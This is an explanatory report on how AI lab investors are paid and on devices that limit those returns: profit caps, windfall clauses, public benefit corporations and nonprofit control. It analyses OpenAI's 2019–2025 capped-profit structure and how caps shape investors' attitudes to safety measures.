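# Profit caps, windfall clauses and nonprofit control over returns to AI lab equity

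## How investors in AI companies are paid, and four ways to limit it

Profit caps, windfall clauses and nonprofit control are legal devices that limit what the owners of an artificial intelligence company can take out of it, or what they can make it do. Most real examples come from two companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and in 2019 began raising money from investors whose returns were capped. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021, and the company later gave the power to elect directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in it. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* treats both as departures from the way Silicon Valley normally divides money and power, which this section describes first.

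### Shares, votes and money

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Suppose a company called Tern AI has one billion shares that trade at $100 each. The US market regulator, the SEC, defines market capitalization as the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares outstanding, so Tern's market capitalization is $100 billion. An early investor who put in $500 million now owns 200 million shares, or 20% of Tern. That stake is worth $20 billion on paper, forty times the original investment.

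An ordinary share carries both economic rights and control rights. Economic rights are a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys it. Control rights are the power to choose directors, or to approve or block decisions. Companies can issue shares that separate these rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes three examples. Its Class T shares carry the right to elect a majority of the board but no economic rights. A single Class F share, held by a company that the founders own, has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and also carries no economic rights. Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, carry full economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one.

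A company can be worth $100 billion without having paid its shareholders anything. Shareholders make money from dividends, which are cash payments from the company's earnings, or by selling shares for more than they paid. Fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends, according to *Stocks*, a guide on the US government site Investor.gov. FINRA's *Stocks*, from the brokerage industry's own regulator, adds that a company can cut or end them at any time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) titled one section "There Will Be No Dividends". If Tern earned $2 billion last year and spent all of it on computers, its early investor received nothing from Tern. The investor can sell shares, but the cash comes from the buyer, and anyone who tried to sell 200 million shares at once would probably get less than $100 for each.

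When a company issues new shares, every existing holder's percentage falls, which is called dilution. If Tern sells 250 million new shares at $100, the early investor goes from 20% to 16%. The investor is no poorer, since Tern now has an extra $25 billion in cash and 16% of $125 billion is still $20 billion. Dilution costs existing holders money only if the new shares are sold for less than they are worth, but it reduces their share of the votes at any price. This is why, as Weiss describes, founders tend to lose control of a startup over successive funding rounds. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a financing that would take one group of investors from about 25% of a company to nearly 85%. Someone else with 10% of that company would end up with roughly 2%.

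An investor's return also depends on the order of payment. If a company fails or is sold, lenders are paid first, then holders of preferred stock. Common stockholders have the residual claim, which is the right to whatever remains. That claim is worthless in a bankruptcy but makes up almost all of the company's value if the company does very well. Venture investors usually hold preferred stock that entitles them to get their money back before common stockholders receive anything. They can also convert it into common stock. If Tern had sold for $1 billion, its early investor would have taken back $500 million instead of 20% of the price, or $200 million. At any price above $2.5 billion, the investor converts and takes the 20%. Weiss notes that the investor's claim has no upper limit because of this conversion right.

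By default, a vast fortune from AI would go to shareholders in proportion to their shares. A profit cap instead gives investors a fixed claim and gives someone else the residual claim, which is a right to whatever is left over. Under OpenAI's cap, the nonprofit held that residual claim.

### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and OpenAI's for-profit arm has been one since October 2025. Companies outside AI use the form too, including the publicly traded insurer Lemonade. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider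 other people's interests only to the extent that doing so serves the stockholders' financial interests.

The difference is clearest when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter in 2022. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but his price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. A PBC's directors have more room to refuse. On July 29, 2026, a Delaware court ruled on their duties for the first time, in a suit over the financing that diluted other holders so heavily. As Simmerman and colleagues summarize the decision, directors who sell control of a PBC must balance all three interests rather than seek only the best price for stockholders.

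The law allows directors to refuse but does not require them to. Under the Delaware Code, a director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For Tern that means $2 billion of stock while it is private and $2 million, or 20,000 shares, once it is listed. PBC status is also easy to give up. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware dropped the supermajority vote it had required for converting into or out of it.

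Weiss goes further and argues that the PBC form adds little, because courts rarely second-guess ordinary directors who can connect a safety decision to long-term shareholder value. That seems right for day-to-day choices but less so for a takeover bid, where the July ruling departs from the ordinary rule. PBC status does not redirect or limit investors' returns in either case.

### Why anyone wanted limits

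Weiss separates the two reasons OpenAI gave for its cap. The first was that if the company succeeded, most of the value should benefit everyone, not only its shareholders. The second was that investors and employees who could expect unlimited gains might push for profit over safety, and a cap was supposed to weaken that temptation.

An example shows why the second worry is reasonable. Suppose Tern could release a product that would add $10 billion to its value but had a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the gain, so on average the release would leave the world worse off. But the early investor's 20% stake would gain $2 billion, and because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares, its worst loss is about $20 billion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of around $200 million, so the investor should strongly favor the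 release unless it also cares about the people who would be hurt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes OpenAI's and Anthropic's unusual structures to this kind of doubt about whether the profit motive can keep AI's risks in check.

Limits on returns can, however, make it harder to raise money and hire. Venture funds lose money on most of the startups they back and depend on a few enormous successes, and startup employees accept lower salaries in return for shares that might become very valuable. A cap reduces those large gains. Weiss calls such limits practically unheard of among startups before OpenAI, and argues that at most AI companies they would drive away money and talent, including what is needed to develop safer products. A few companies that investors are eager to fund can probably adopt limits anyway.

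### Four devices at a $100 billion company

**A ceiling on payouts.** Suppose Tern's early investor had agreed to receive at most 20 times its $500 million, or $10 billion, with anything above that going to a nonprofit. If a buyer pays $100 billion for Tern, the investor's 20% comes to $20 billion. It keeps $10 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $10 billion. If the ceiling were 100 times the investment, or $50 billion, the investor would not reach it until Tern sold for $250 billion. If nobody buys Tern and it pays no dividends, the investor receives nothing, so the ceiling has no effect.

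**A promised share of profits.** Tern could instead sign a contract to give away 10% of any year's profit above $10 billion. The windfall clause is a promise of this type. With $2 billion of profit this year, Tern would owe nothing, whatever its market value. In a year with $30 billion of profit, it would owe $2 billion. All shareholders would bear this cost in proportion to their stakes, and the early investor's share would be $400 million. The amount owed depends on how the contract defines profit. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but reported a loss of about $80 billion, because its rising share price forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. A contract that used this reported figure as its measure of profit would have required no payment.

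**Shares held for the public.** Tern could issue about 53 million new shares to a charitable fund, giving it 5% of the enlarged total. The fund would hold $5 billion of stock, and the early investor's stake would shrink from $20 billion to $19 billion. This works at any company value, with no threshold, and the fund's stake gains value as Tern does. However, the fund can't spend anything until it receives dividends or finds buyers for its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced such a stake, starting at 5% of the shares, with more to follow at the board's discretion as the company's value rises. The whole plan is subject to stockholder approval. Such a stake does little to curb risk-taking, since the fund too would gain about $500 million from Tern's dangerous product.

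**Control by people with no financial stake.** Finally, Tern could let a group of trustees who own no shares elect three of its five directors. The early investor would still have $20 billion, but the trustees' directors would hold a majority on the board. Suppose a rival bids $130 billion for Tern and plans to scrap its safety testing. The trustees' directors could reject the bid if Tern's charter and state law allow it, and the early investor would forgo a $6 billion gain. They could also hold back the product with the 1% chance of disaster. But they might instead approve both the sale and the product, because control rights don't guarantee how directors will vote.

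### Two senses of "binds"

A limit of this sort can bind in two senses. It takes effect when events reach its trigger, and it survives if nobody has removed or evaded it by then. Tern's 100-times cap might survive for decades as a valid contract but never take effect, because the company never reaches $250 billion. Its 20-times cap has a lower trigger of $50 billion, but it would never take effect if investors negotiated it away when Tern was worth $40 billion.

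| Device | Takes effect when | Does not survive if |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on payouts | a holder's receipts reach the agreed multiple | the parties remove the ceiling, or holders profit by another route, such as selling services to the company |
| Promised share of profits | a year's profit passes the threshold | the parties rewrite the contract, or the company books its profit elsewhere |
| Shares held for the public | the fund receives the shares | the company takes the shares back, or new issues dilute them to very little |
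| Control without a financial stake | the outsiders can outvote everyone else on the board | stockholders amend the charter, or investors, staff and suppliers can force the board to give way |

The last row has a real counterpart in Anthropic's Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent.

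Limits on investors' returns may not survive, for reasons that apply to companies in general. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure. In their argument, as recounted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a bidder who plans to drop a company's costly commitment offers a high price for the company. Small shareholders may dislike the plan, but each knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors anticipate this and drop the commitment themselves to keep their jobs. The chapter adds that in AI companies the pressure may come less from shareholders than from employees and suppliers who stand to share in the profits and are hard to replace.

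This problem gets worse for a profit cap as the company becomes more valuable. If Tern is sold for $50 billion, removing its 20-times cap gains the early investor nothing. In a sale at $100 billion it gains the investor $10 billion, and at $1 trillion it gains $190 billion. An investor might readily accept such a cap at the outset, when a trillion-dollar Tern is a remote possibility, and then have strong reason to fight it as that outcome becomes more likely.

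## OpenAI's capped-profit structure, 2019 to 2025

For its first three years, OpenAI relied on donors and had no shareholders. By 2017 its founders doubted that donations would pay for the computing power needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI loosely defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. In March 2019 they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could profit from it up to a limit, and everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The cap lasted until October 2025, when the company switched to conventional shares, as OpenAI's *Our structure* describes.

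OpenAI published only an outline of the terms. Most of the figures became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, who sued OpenAI and Microsoft over what he saw as the betrayal of a charity. In January 2026 the judge set out many of the contract terms, mostly as undisputed facts, in a ruling that FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether the structure had treated the nonprofit fairly.

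### A partnership under a nonprofit

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit transferred nearly all of its intellectual property and all of its staff to the partnership but kept control and the residual claim.

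Everyone who took a stake in the partnership signed an agreement that its duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the nonprofit's principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at any time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors. So an investor had no obvious way to force a payout. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a draft announcement he sent to Musk that investors "should never expect a profit".

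Microsoft had more say than the other investors because its $1 billion investment in July 2019 made up about 85% of the limited partners' capital. Court filings that GeekWire reviewed show that certain major decisions, including payouts, mergers and changes to the company's structure, needed approval from partners who had contributed a majority of that capital. Microsoft could therefore veto any of these decisions, although it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit could still refuse to pay investors.

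By January 2023, OpenAI Global, LLC had replaced the partnership. The nonprofit controlled the new company through intermediate companies. Weiss found that Microsoft seems to have held its economic rights directly, while employees, other investors and the nonprofit held theirs through a holding company. According to Hays (2024), in *OpenAI’s $100 billion mega deal doesn’t make a lot of sense*, equity took the form of "profit participation units", which were claims on future profits, instead of ordinary startup shares.

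### What each holder could receive

OpenAI said that its first round of investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that it negotiated each partner's cap in advance. It expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell.

Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The University of Michigan invested $20 million, so the most it could receive under the cap was 100 times that, or $2 billion. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* mistook this maximum for a valuation, describing the stake as "now worth" $2 billion because a court exhibit listed that figure as the university's "target redemption amount".

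The same exhibit lists Khosla Ventures and a foundation of the investor Reid Hoffman at $50 million each, along with two smaller backers. Microsoft's terms are in the January 2026 ruling. Two accounts of the employees' share differ slightly. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported from documents he had seen that employees and the other venture investors could together receive some $150 billion. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial summary of the court filings, assigns the whole $150 billion to a company that held the employees' interests. Both may be describing the same pool, since venture firms were then buying units from employees.

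The nonprofit also had a capped claim, separate from the residual. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side called as an expert, testified that the agreement valued the intellectual property contributed by the nonprofit at $60.8 million and allowed the nonprofit to receive up to 100 times that amount (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

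| Holder | Put in | Ceiling | Multiple | How the terms became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investors | at least $133 million | at least $13.3 billion | 100 | OpenAI published the multiple; the sums come from a court exhibit |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | court ruling |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | court ruling |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 | court ruling |
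| Employees, perhaps with some investors | mainly work | about $150 billion | none stated | press report and unofficial summary |
| The nonprofit | intellectual property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 | expert testimony for Musk |

Multiples did fall, as OpenAI had forecast, at least for Microsoft. The ceilings in the table add up to about $261 billion, while Schizer put the total at $275 billion, so the table probably omits some investors. An OpenAI representative testified that the total was "north of $250 billion". The judge gave that figure in her account of 2019, but $72 billion of Microsoft's ceilings came later, so it is probably the total as of 2023.

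First-round investors put in so little money that, even at 100 times their investment, their known claims make up only about 5% of the $275 billion total. Employees had more than half and Microsoft a third.

### The order of payment

Kahn's documents describe the order that applied after Microsoft's 2023 investment:

1. The first investors get back the money they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
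3. Microsoft's share drops to 49%, and the other investors and employees take another 49%.
4. Microsoft stops at $92 billion and the others stop at about $150 billion.
5. Their shares of any further profit go to the nonprofit.

The two 49% shares leave 2%, which is close to the nonprofit's $6.08 billion out of $275 billion, so the nonprofit probably collected its own capped claim through that 2%. Kahn described the $92 billion as profit, but it equals the sum of the three ceilings in the court ruling, which suggests that it included the return of Microsoft's original investment.

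The first-round investors' place in the payout order is less certain. In Kahn's account, only their original capital came ahead of Microsoft. Particle's *Court Filing Shows Michigan’s Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet*, a summary of press coverage of the court exhibit, lists them ahead of Microsoft in any distribution, which could mean they would collect their full 100-times return first. In that case, they would have reached their cap after OpenAI had paid out only about $13 billion.

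Suppose OpenAI had paid out $100 billion in total under Kahn's version, with the other investors and employees taking the 25% that Microsoft left in the second step. Microsoft would have received about $53 billion, the other investors and employees about $45 billion, and the nonprofit less than $2 billion. At $275 billion, all the investors and employees would have reached their caps, and the nonprofit would have had about $6 billion. The nonprofit would have received everything after that, giving it $231 billion, or 46%, if total payouts had reached $500 billion.

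Schizer criticized the arrangement because the nonprofit stood to get only about 2% of the first $275 billion, while Microsoft would get fifteen times as much. Those figures are accurate but leave out the residual claim, which was the main thing the nonprofit received in exchange for its technology and staff. That claim would have been worth a great deal if OpenAI became enormously profitable, but nothing if it was only an ordinary success. Since the nonprofit gave up nearly everything it owned, it might reasonably have wanted more from an ordinary success.

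### AGI and Microsoft's licence

In 2024 OpenAI's website stated that AGI was "explicitly carved out" of all its commercial and licensing agreements with Microsoft, as Weiss notes. This exclusion mattered because the profit cap covered only the return on Microsoft's investment. The cap did not limit what Microsoft earned by using OpenAI's models in its own products or by renting computers to OpenAI through its cloud business, Azure. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected the Azure revenue to far exceed the capped return if OpenAI succeeded, according to emails that GeekWire reviewed. The AGI exclusion would have limited some of Microsoft's uncapped income, because Microsoft would have kept its licence to earlier models but had no right to sell AGI.

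The effect on investors' returns is less clear. Hays wrote that AGI would fall outside the terms of every existing investor deal, so that investors might get no return from it. But the published wording concerns licences, which are separate from an investor's right to a share of profits. If OpenAI Global had built AGI and made $400 billion by selling access to it, that money would have gone through the same payout order as any other, and Microsoft would have collected up to its ceiling, unless some unpublished term kept the money out of OpenAI Global's profits. Investors would have missed out if the nonprofit had kept AGI outside the company or decided not to sell it. OpenAI left both options open in 2019, when it wrote that it hoped to work out how to create a return only after it had created safe AGI.

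It is also unclear whether the exclusion outlasted Microsoft's 2023 investment. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that the 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI, according to Luciano-Adams, but OpenAI's website still described the exclusion in August 2024. The contract may have distinguished between access to the technology and the right to sell it, but neither account shows whether it did. Under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel has verified, according to Fortune (2025).

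### A cap that rises 20% a year

Under Microsoft's 2023 contract, the company's $60 billion ceiling rose by 20% a year from January 2025. It is unclear how many other ceilings rose. The judge mentioned the increase only for the 2023 investment, but Luciano-Adams and The Next Web both describe a January 2023 Microsoft board memo that applied it to the full $92 billion, and Schizer spoke of 20% increases for investors generally. OpenAI did not mention such an increase in its 2019 announcement.

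If the rise did cover the first round, the cap after *n* increases would be 100 × 1.2ⁿ times the original investment, doubling every 3.8 years. The investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $6.2 billion after ten years, when the cap would be about 619 times the investment, and $38 billion after twenty, when it would be about 3,834 times.

Such a cap takes effect only if an investor's total receipts grow faster than 20% a year for long enough to catch up with it. An investor that has received ten times its money when the cap stands at 100 times will never reach the cap if its total receipts then grow by 20% a year. It would take about 29 years at 30% growth and about ten years at 50%.

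Equal annual payments are even less likely to catch up with the cap. If the $10 million investor had received nothing so far, it would need about $500 million a year, fifty times its original stake, to reach the cap in the fifth year. At $400 million a year it would never reach the cap, which would rise by more than that amount every year from the fifth year on. These figures assume that the 20% annual increase applies to the whole cap. If it applied only to the unpaid part, like interest on a loan, any steady payment above $200 million a year would eventually pay it off.

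OpenAI could not have paid anything close to this. The first increase alone added $12 billion to Microsoft's ceiling. Hays put OpenAI's annual revenue in August 2024 at just over $3 billion, and the company was far from profitable. Schizer pointed out that each increase for investors also reduced the residual that would otherwise go to the nonprofit.

There is a reasonable case for raising the ceiling over time, because under a fixed ceiling, investors' maximum annual return falls the longer they wait. Six times your money is a return of 43% a year if you get it after five years but only 9% a year after twenty. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the terms in court by saying that Microsoft could have lost everything. That is a good argument for a high multiple, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling should grow by 20% a year indefinitely. At that rate, a company could grow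 quickly for decades without its nonprofit receiving the residual.

### Was 100 times too high or too low?

People complained from the start that the cap was too high to matter. On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch reported concern that it was a limit in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have been enough. Hood wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025), the economist Luigi Zingales called 100 times an "almost infinite return". Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, recalled that when she first heard of the cap, she thought the nonprofit would never get any money.

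OpenAI defended the cap of 100 times an investor's money as "commensurate with the risks". In 2019 it had about 100 employees and was telling investors that it would concentrate on new technology rather than commercial products. Vinod Khosla, whose $50 million was twice his firm's largest previous first investment, told Fortune (2026) that he sent his own investors a letter of apology because he knew how foolhardy it looked. Ignoring smaller payoffs, an investor capped at 100 times breaks even on average with a 1% chance of reaching the cap, while one capped at 20 times needs a 5% chance. In 2019 a sensible person could easily have put OpenAI's chances between 1% and 5%.

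Four months after the announcement, Microsoft accepted a cap of 20 times its investment on a far larger sum. That suggests OpenAI could have set its original cap below 100 times, though Microsoft also expected cloud revenue, which an ordinary venture fund would not have received.

The opposite complaint is that the cap became too low once OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether a first-round investor would have made more than 100 times its money by then depends on OpenAI's 2019 valuation, which the company did not give in its announcement. With ordinary shares and no dilution, an investor would have made 100 times its money by April 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, if it had invested at a valuation of $3 billion or less. By March 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, the valuation at entry could have been as high as $8.5 billion. If new share issues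 had halved the investor's percentage in the meantime, those limits would be $1.5 billion and $4.3 billion. First-round investors could well have reached their cap by 2026, and further growth would then have earned them nothing.

The lower multiples would have limited returns at much lower company values. Kahn gave OpenAI's reported valuation in January 2023 as $29 billion. An investor who bought ordinary shares at that price would have made six times its money, Microsoft's multiple that month, once the company was worth $174 billion, again ignoring dilution. By October 2024 the valuation was already $157 billion, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's valuation grew much faster than the cap, though its profits did not. Two increases of 20% would have raised the threshold to about $250 billion by January 2026, well below $852 billion.

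The cap was supposed to stop investors from gaining further once OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, so that limit looks like a problem only from the investors' side. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a 2025 appeal against OpenAI's restructuring plans, quotes Altman's 2020 remark that a successful AGI company might capture "all future value in the universe", and that it was not okay for one group of investors to have that. A cap can be too low for the nonprofit's purposes if it stops the company from raising money it needs. But Chan Loui noted that OpenAI had raised very large sums with the 100-times cap in place. She inferred from the wish to remove it that OpenAI's backers must expect to make "lots more than a trillion dollars".

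The complaint that the cap was too high is more serious, because it concerns whether the nonprofit would ever have been paid. That depends on the total of all the caps. If a buyer had paid $157 billion for OpenAI in October 2024, the whole sum would have gone toward the first $275 billion of claims, and the nonprofit would have received only a few billion dollars. Its residual claim would have paid nothing in that sale, though the claim still had some value because OpenAI might grow.

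At a valuation of $852 billion, two 20% increases in Microsoft's $60 billion ceiling would have brought the total of all ceilings to about $301 billion, leaving $551 billion for the nonprofit. If every ceiling had risen by 20% twice, the nonprofit would have been left with about $456 billion. These figures overstate the nonprofit's share because they omit the claims of investors who joined after 2023, including those in a $122 billion funding round in March 2026. Those investors were buying uncapped shares and would presumably have paid less for capped ones. Even so, the nonprofit's share could plausibly have been around half of the company.

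The caps were too high to matter at any price a buyer might have paid during OpenAI's first several years as a capped-profit company, but they did matter at the values it reached later. OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. Even ten times $275 billion is $2.75 trillion, so the structure always depended on OpenAI becoming one of the most valuable companies in the world. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that OpenAI said in May 2025 that capped profits had made sense when one dominant AGI effort seemed likely, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

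## How a profit cap changes what investors want

OpenAI gave two reasons for its cap, sharing the gains and weakening the temptation to put profit before safety, and either could hold without the other. It gave only the first in its 2019 announcement. The second appeared in a later description of its structure, quoted by Weiss, about balancing "commerciality with safety and sustainability". Paying returns above the cap to the nonprofit was enough to share the gains, but the cap could make people behave more safely only if it changed what investors wanted in the right direction.

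### The case for weakening the motive

Weiss reconstructs the reasoning behind the second purpose. Investors care about other people to some extent and will give up some money to protect them, but a large enough profit can overcome that concern. A cap limits the profit, so investors have less to tempt them.

The risky product at the fictional company Tern shows how strong the effect can be. The product would probably add $10 billion to Tern's value, but it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless. Without a cap, the release would raise the investor's average payout in a sale from $20 billion to about $21.8 billion. With a cap of 20 times its investment, the investor would already receive the maximum of $10 billion without the product. The release would then only add a 1% chance of getting nothing, which costs the investor $100 million on average, so even a purely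 selfish investor should oppose it.

A capped investor who owns a share *s* of a company that sells for *V* receives *sV* or the cap *C*, whichever is smaller. The payout rises with the company's value until that value reaches *C*/*s*, then stays flat. Tern's investor reaches that point at $50 billion. A cap that rises every year, like the one on Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI, raises that point too, so an investor may keep an ordinary shareholder's motives for a very long time.

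*Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025) records a debate between Weiss and Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the "Not for Private Gain" letters against the company's restructuring. Hedley argued that OpenAI could raise the money it needed by offering fairly ordinary returns, without promising investors the extraordinary wealth that AGI might bring. Hedley gave an example of a conflict in which investors want a model released next week but its safety tests need two more months.

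Weiss replied that safety is often good for business, and that the public might also gain if a more conventional structure made OpenAI a stronger competitor. Hedley agreed that investors' and the public's interests overlap a great deal, but said that the safeguards matter only where those interests diverge. Weiss's paper concedes that in those cases a cap must bring an investor's interests somewhat closer to society's, unless it is too high to affect any payout the investor could reasonably expect.

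However, the cap does not reduce investors' incentive to pursue returns below it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes a 2025 court brief in which former staff warned that shareholders in control of OpenAI would want to "race ahead to catch up" with a rival, even by cutting corners on safety. Capped investors who had not yet been paid would have had much the same motive. At OpenAI, they and the employees held claims of roughly $275 billion that they could lose if the company fell behind.

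### A good safety feature that a capped owner would block

Weiss's main objection is that a capped owner dislikes financial risk of every kind, including the risk that comes with some useful safety measures. In his example, Romeo and Juliette each own half of a startup called Alpha, which they expect to sell for $100 million. They will receive money only from the sale. Romeo's payout is capped, with any excess going to a nonprofit, while Juliette's is uncapped.

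Alpha's managers want to add a safety feature that would benefit society. It has a 50% chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, for instance by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because the feature costs more to develop than it saves. On average, the price rises by $5 million. Juliette would receive either $60 million or $45 million. Her average payout rises by $2.5 million to $52.5 million, so she supports the feature even if she doesn't care about society. Whether Romeo supports it depends on his cap.

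| Romeo's cap | Payout without the feature | Payout if the price falls | Payout if the price rises | Average with the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | none |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $45 million | $60 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |

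With the $5 million cap, Romeo gets the same amount whatever happens, so even a slight concern for other people would lead him to support the feature. With the $500 million cap, he is in the same position as Juliette. The $50 million cap is the harmful one because Romeo would receive exactly that much without the feature. If the feature succeeds, his half is worth $60 million, but the extra $10 million goes to the nonprofit. If it fails, he loses $5 million. Because he bears half of any loss and gets none of the gain, he should vote against the feature even though it benefits society, Juliette and the nonprofit.

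Weiss compares capped owners to lenders, who receive the same repayment however well a borrower does and therefore prefer cautious borrowers. He expects capped owners to resist any plan that gives up value today for a possible gain later, which could include stricter safety standards.

With these numbers, Romeo loses money on average from the feature only if his cap is in a fairly narrow range, between $45 million and $55 million. The range widens with the size of the possible loss. If the feature had even odds of halving Alpha's price or raising it by more than half, he would lose money at any cap between $25 million and $75 million. A softer limit, which took only part of the profit above a threshold, would reduce the harm. If Romeo kept half of everything above $50 million, the original feature would cost him nothing on average, and if he kept more than half, he would gain from it. A windfall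 clause is a softer limit of this kind.

The example also treats Alpha's expected price as certain, which a startup's price rarely is. Suppose Alpha instead had a 10% chance of selling for $1 billion and a 90% chance of being worthless. Its average price would still be $100 million. But whether the feature raised the $1 billion price by 20% or lowered it by 10%, Romeo would receive his $50 million and have no reason to object. The middle case arises only if owners can predict that the price will land close to the cap. OpenAI may have been in this position in early 2025, when investors valued it at $300 billion and the capped claims came to around $275 billion. Even then, the valuation averaged very different possible outcomes, many of them far from the cap.

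More importantly, many safety measures work like insurance. Suppose Alpha will sell for $120 million unless its product causes a disaster, which has a 10% chance and would leave the company worthless. More testing would remove the danger but reduce the price by $15 million. The average price would fall from $108 million to $105 million, so Juliette would lose $1.5 million and might well refuse. Under his $50 million cap, Romeo's average payout would rise from $45 million to $50 million. The capped owner therefore wants the testing, for the same reason he opposed the feature in Weiss's example.

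Testing, delayed releases and restrictions on who can use a model mostly resemble this second case, since their cost is fairly predictable and they reduce the chance of a large loss. Weiss's objection applies better when a company bets on an expensive new safety technology that may not pay off. A cap near the expected payout probably does more good than harm, though nobody has measured this at a real company.

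### Profits outside the shares

Weiss's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a cap affects only what an investor earns from its shares, and many investors in AI companies want something else. In 2023, deals that included a corporate investor accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups worldwide, according to PitchBook data that Weiss cites. He also cites Strebulaev and Wang's survey of 79 corporate venture arms, the units through which large companies invest in startups. Only 11% said they put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as getting early access to technology or creating demand for the parent company's products.

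The first figure overstates how much corporations themselves put in, because it counts all the money in those deals, including money from ordinary venture funds that invested alongside them. The survey covered corporate investors in general, not just those in AI. Still, Microsoft fits the pattern well, since its finance chief expected the company to earn far more from selling cloud computing to OpenAI than from its capped return.

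Weiss cites three 2024 deals as further evidence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hired staff from the startups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection and licensed their technology without buying the companies. The licence fees went toward repaying the startups' investors. A large company can evidently get the people and technology it wants from a startup without earning anything on shares.

Founders can have outside interests too. OpenAI reportedly made or discussed deals with companies in which Sam Altman held stakes, including the fusion energy startup Helion. Such a deal weakens a cap even at a fair price, because it gives the founder another way to profit from the lab's growth.

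Suppose Tern's early investor also rents computers to Tern, and the risky product would bring it $1 billion in extra profit from those rentals. With the 20-times cap, the investor would lose about $100 million on its shares but gain roughly $900 million overall, so it would favor the release after all. Without the cap, it would gain about $2.8 billion. The cap reduces the investor's incentive to favor the release by around two-thirds but doesn't eliminate it.

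*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls suppliers in this position "superstakeholders", a term that also covers employees paid in equity. OpenAI's cap applied to employees too, but their ceiling of about $150 billion was so high that, for most of the time the cap existed, it would have affected them about as little as the $500 million cap affects Romeo.

### Who holds the veto

Romeo can block the safety feature only because Weiss gives each owner a veto over safety decisions. Without that veto, Alpha's managers, whom Weiss assumes to be committed to safety and free of personal interests, would go ahead with the feature. OpenAI's structure was closer to the arrangement without a safety veto, since directors with no financial stake decided any conflict between investors and the mission. Microsoft's reported vetoes covered matters such as payouts and mergers rather than product safety.

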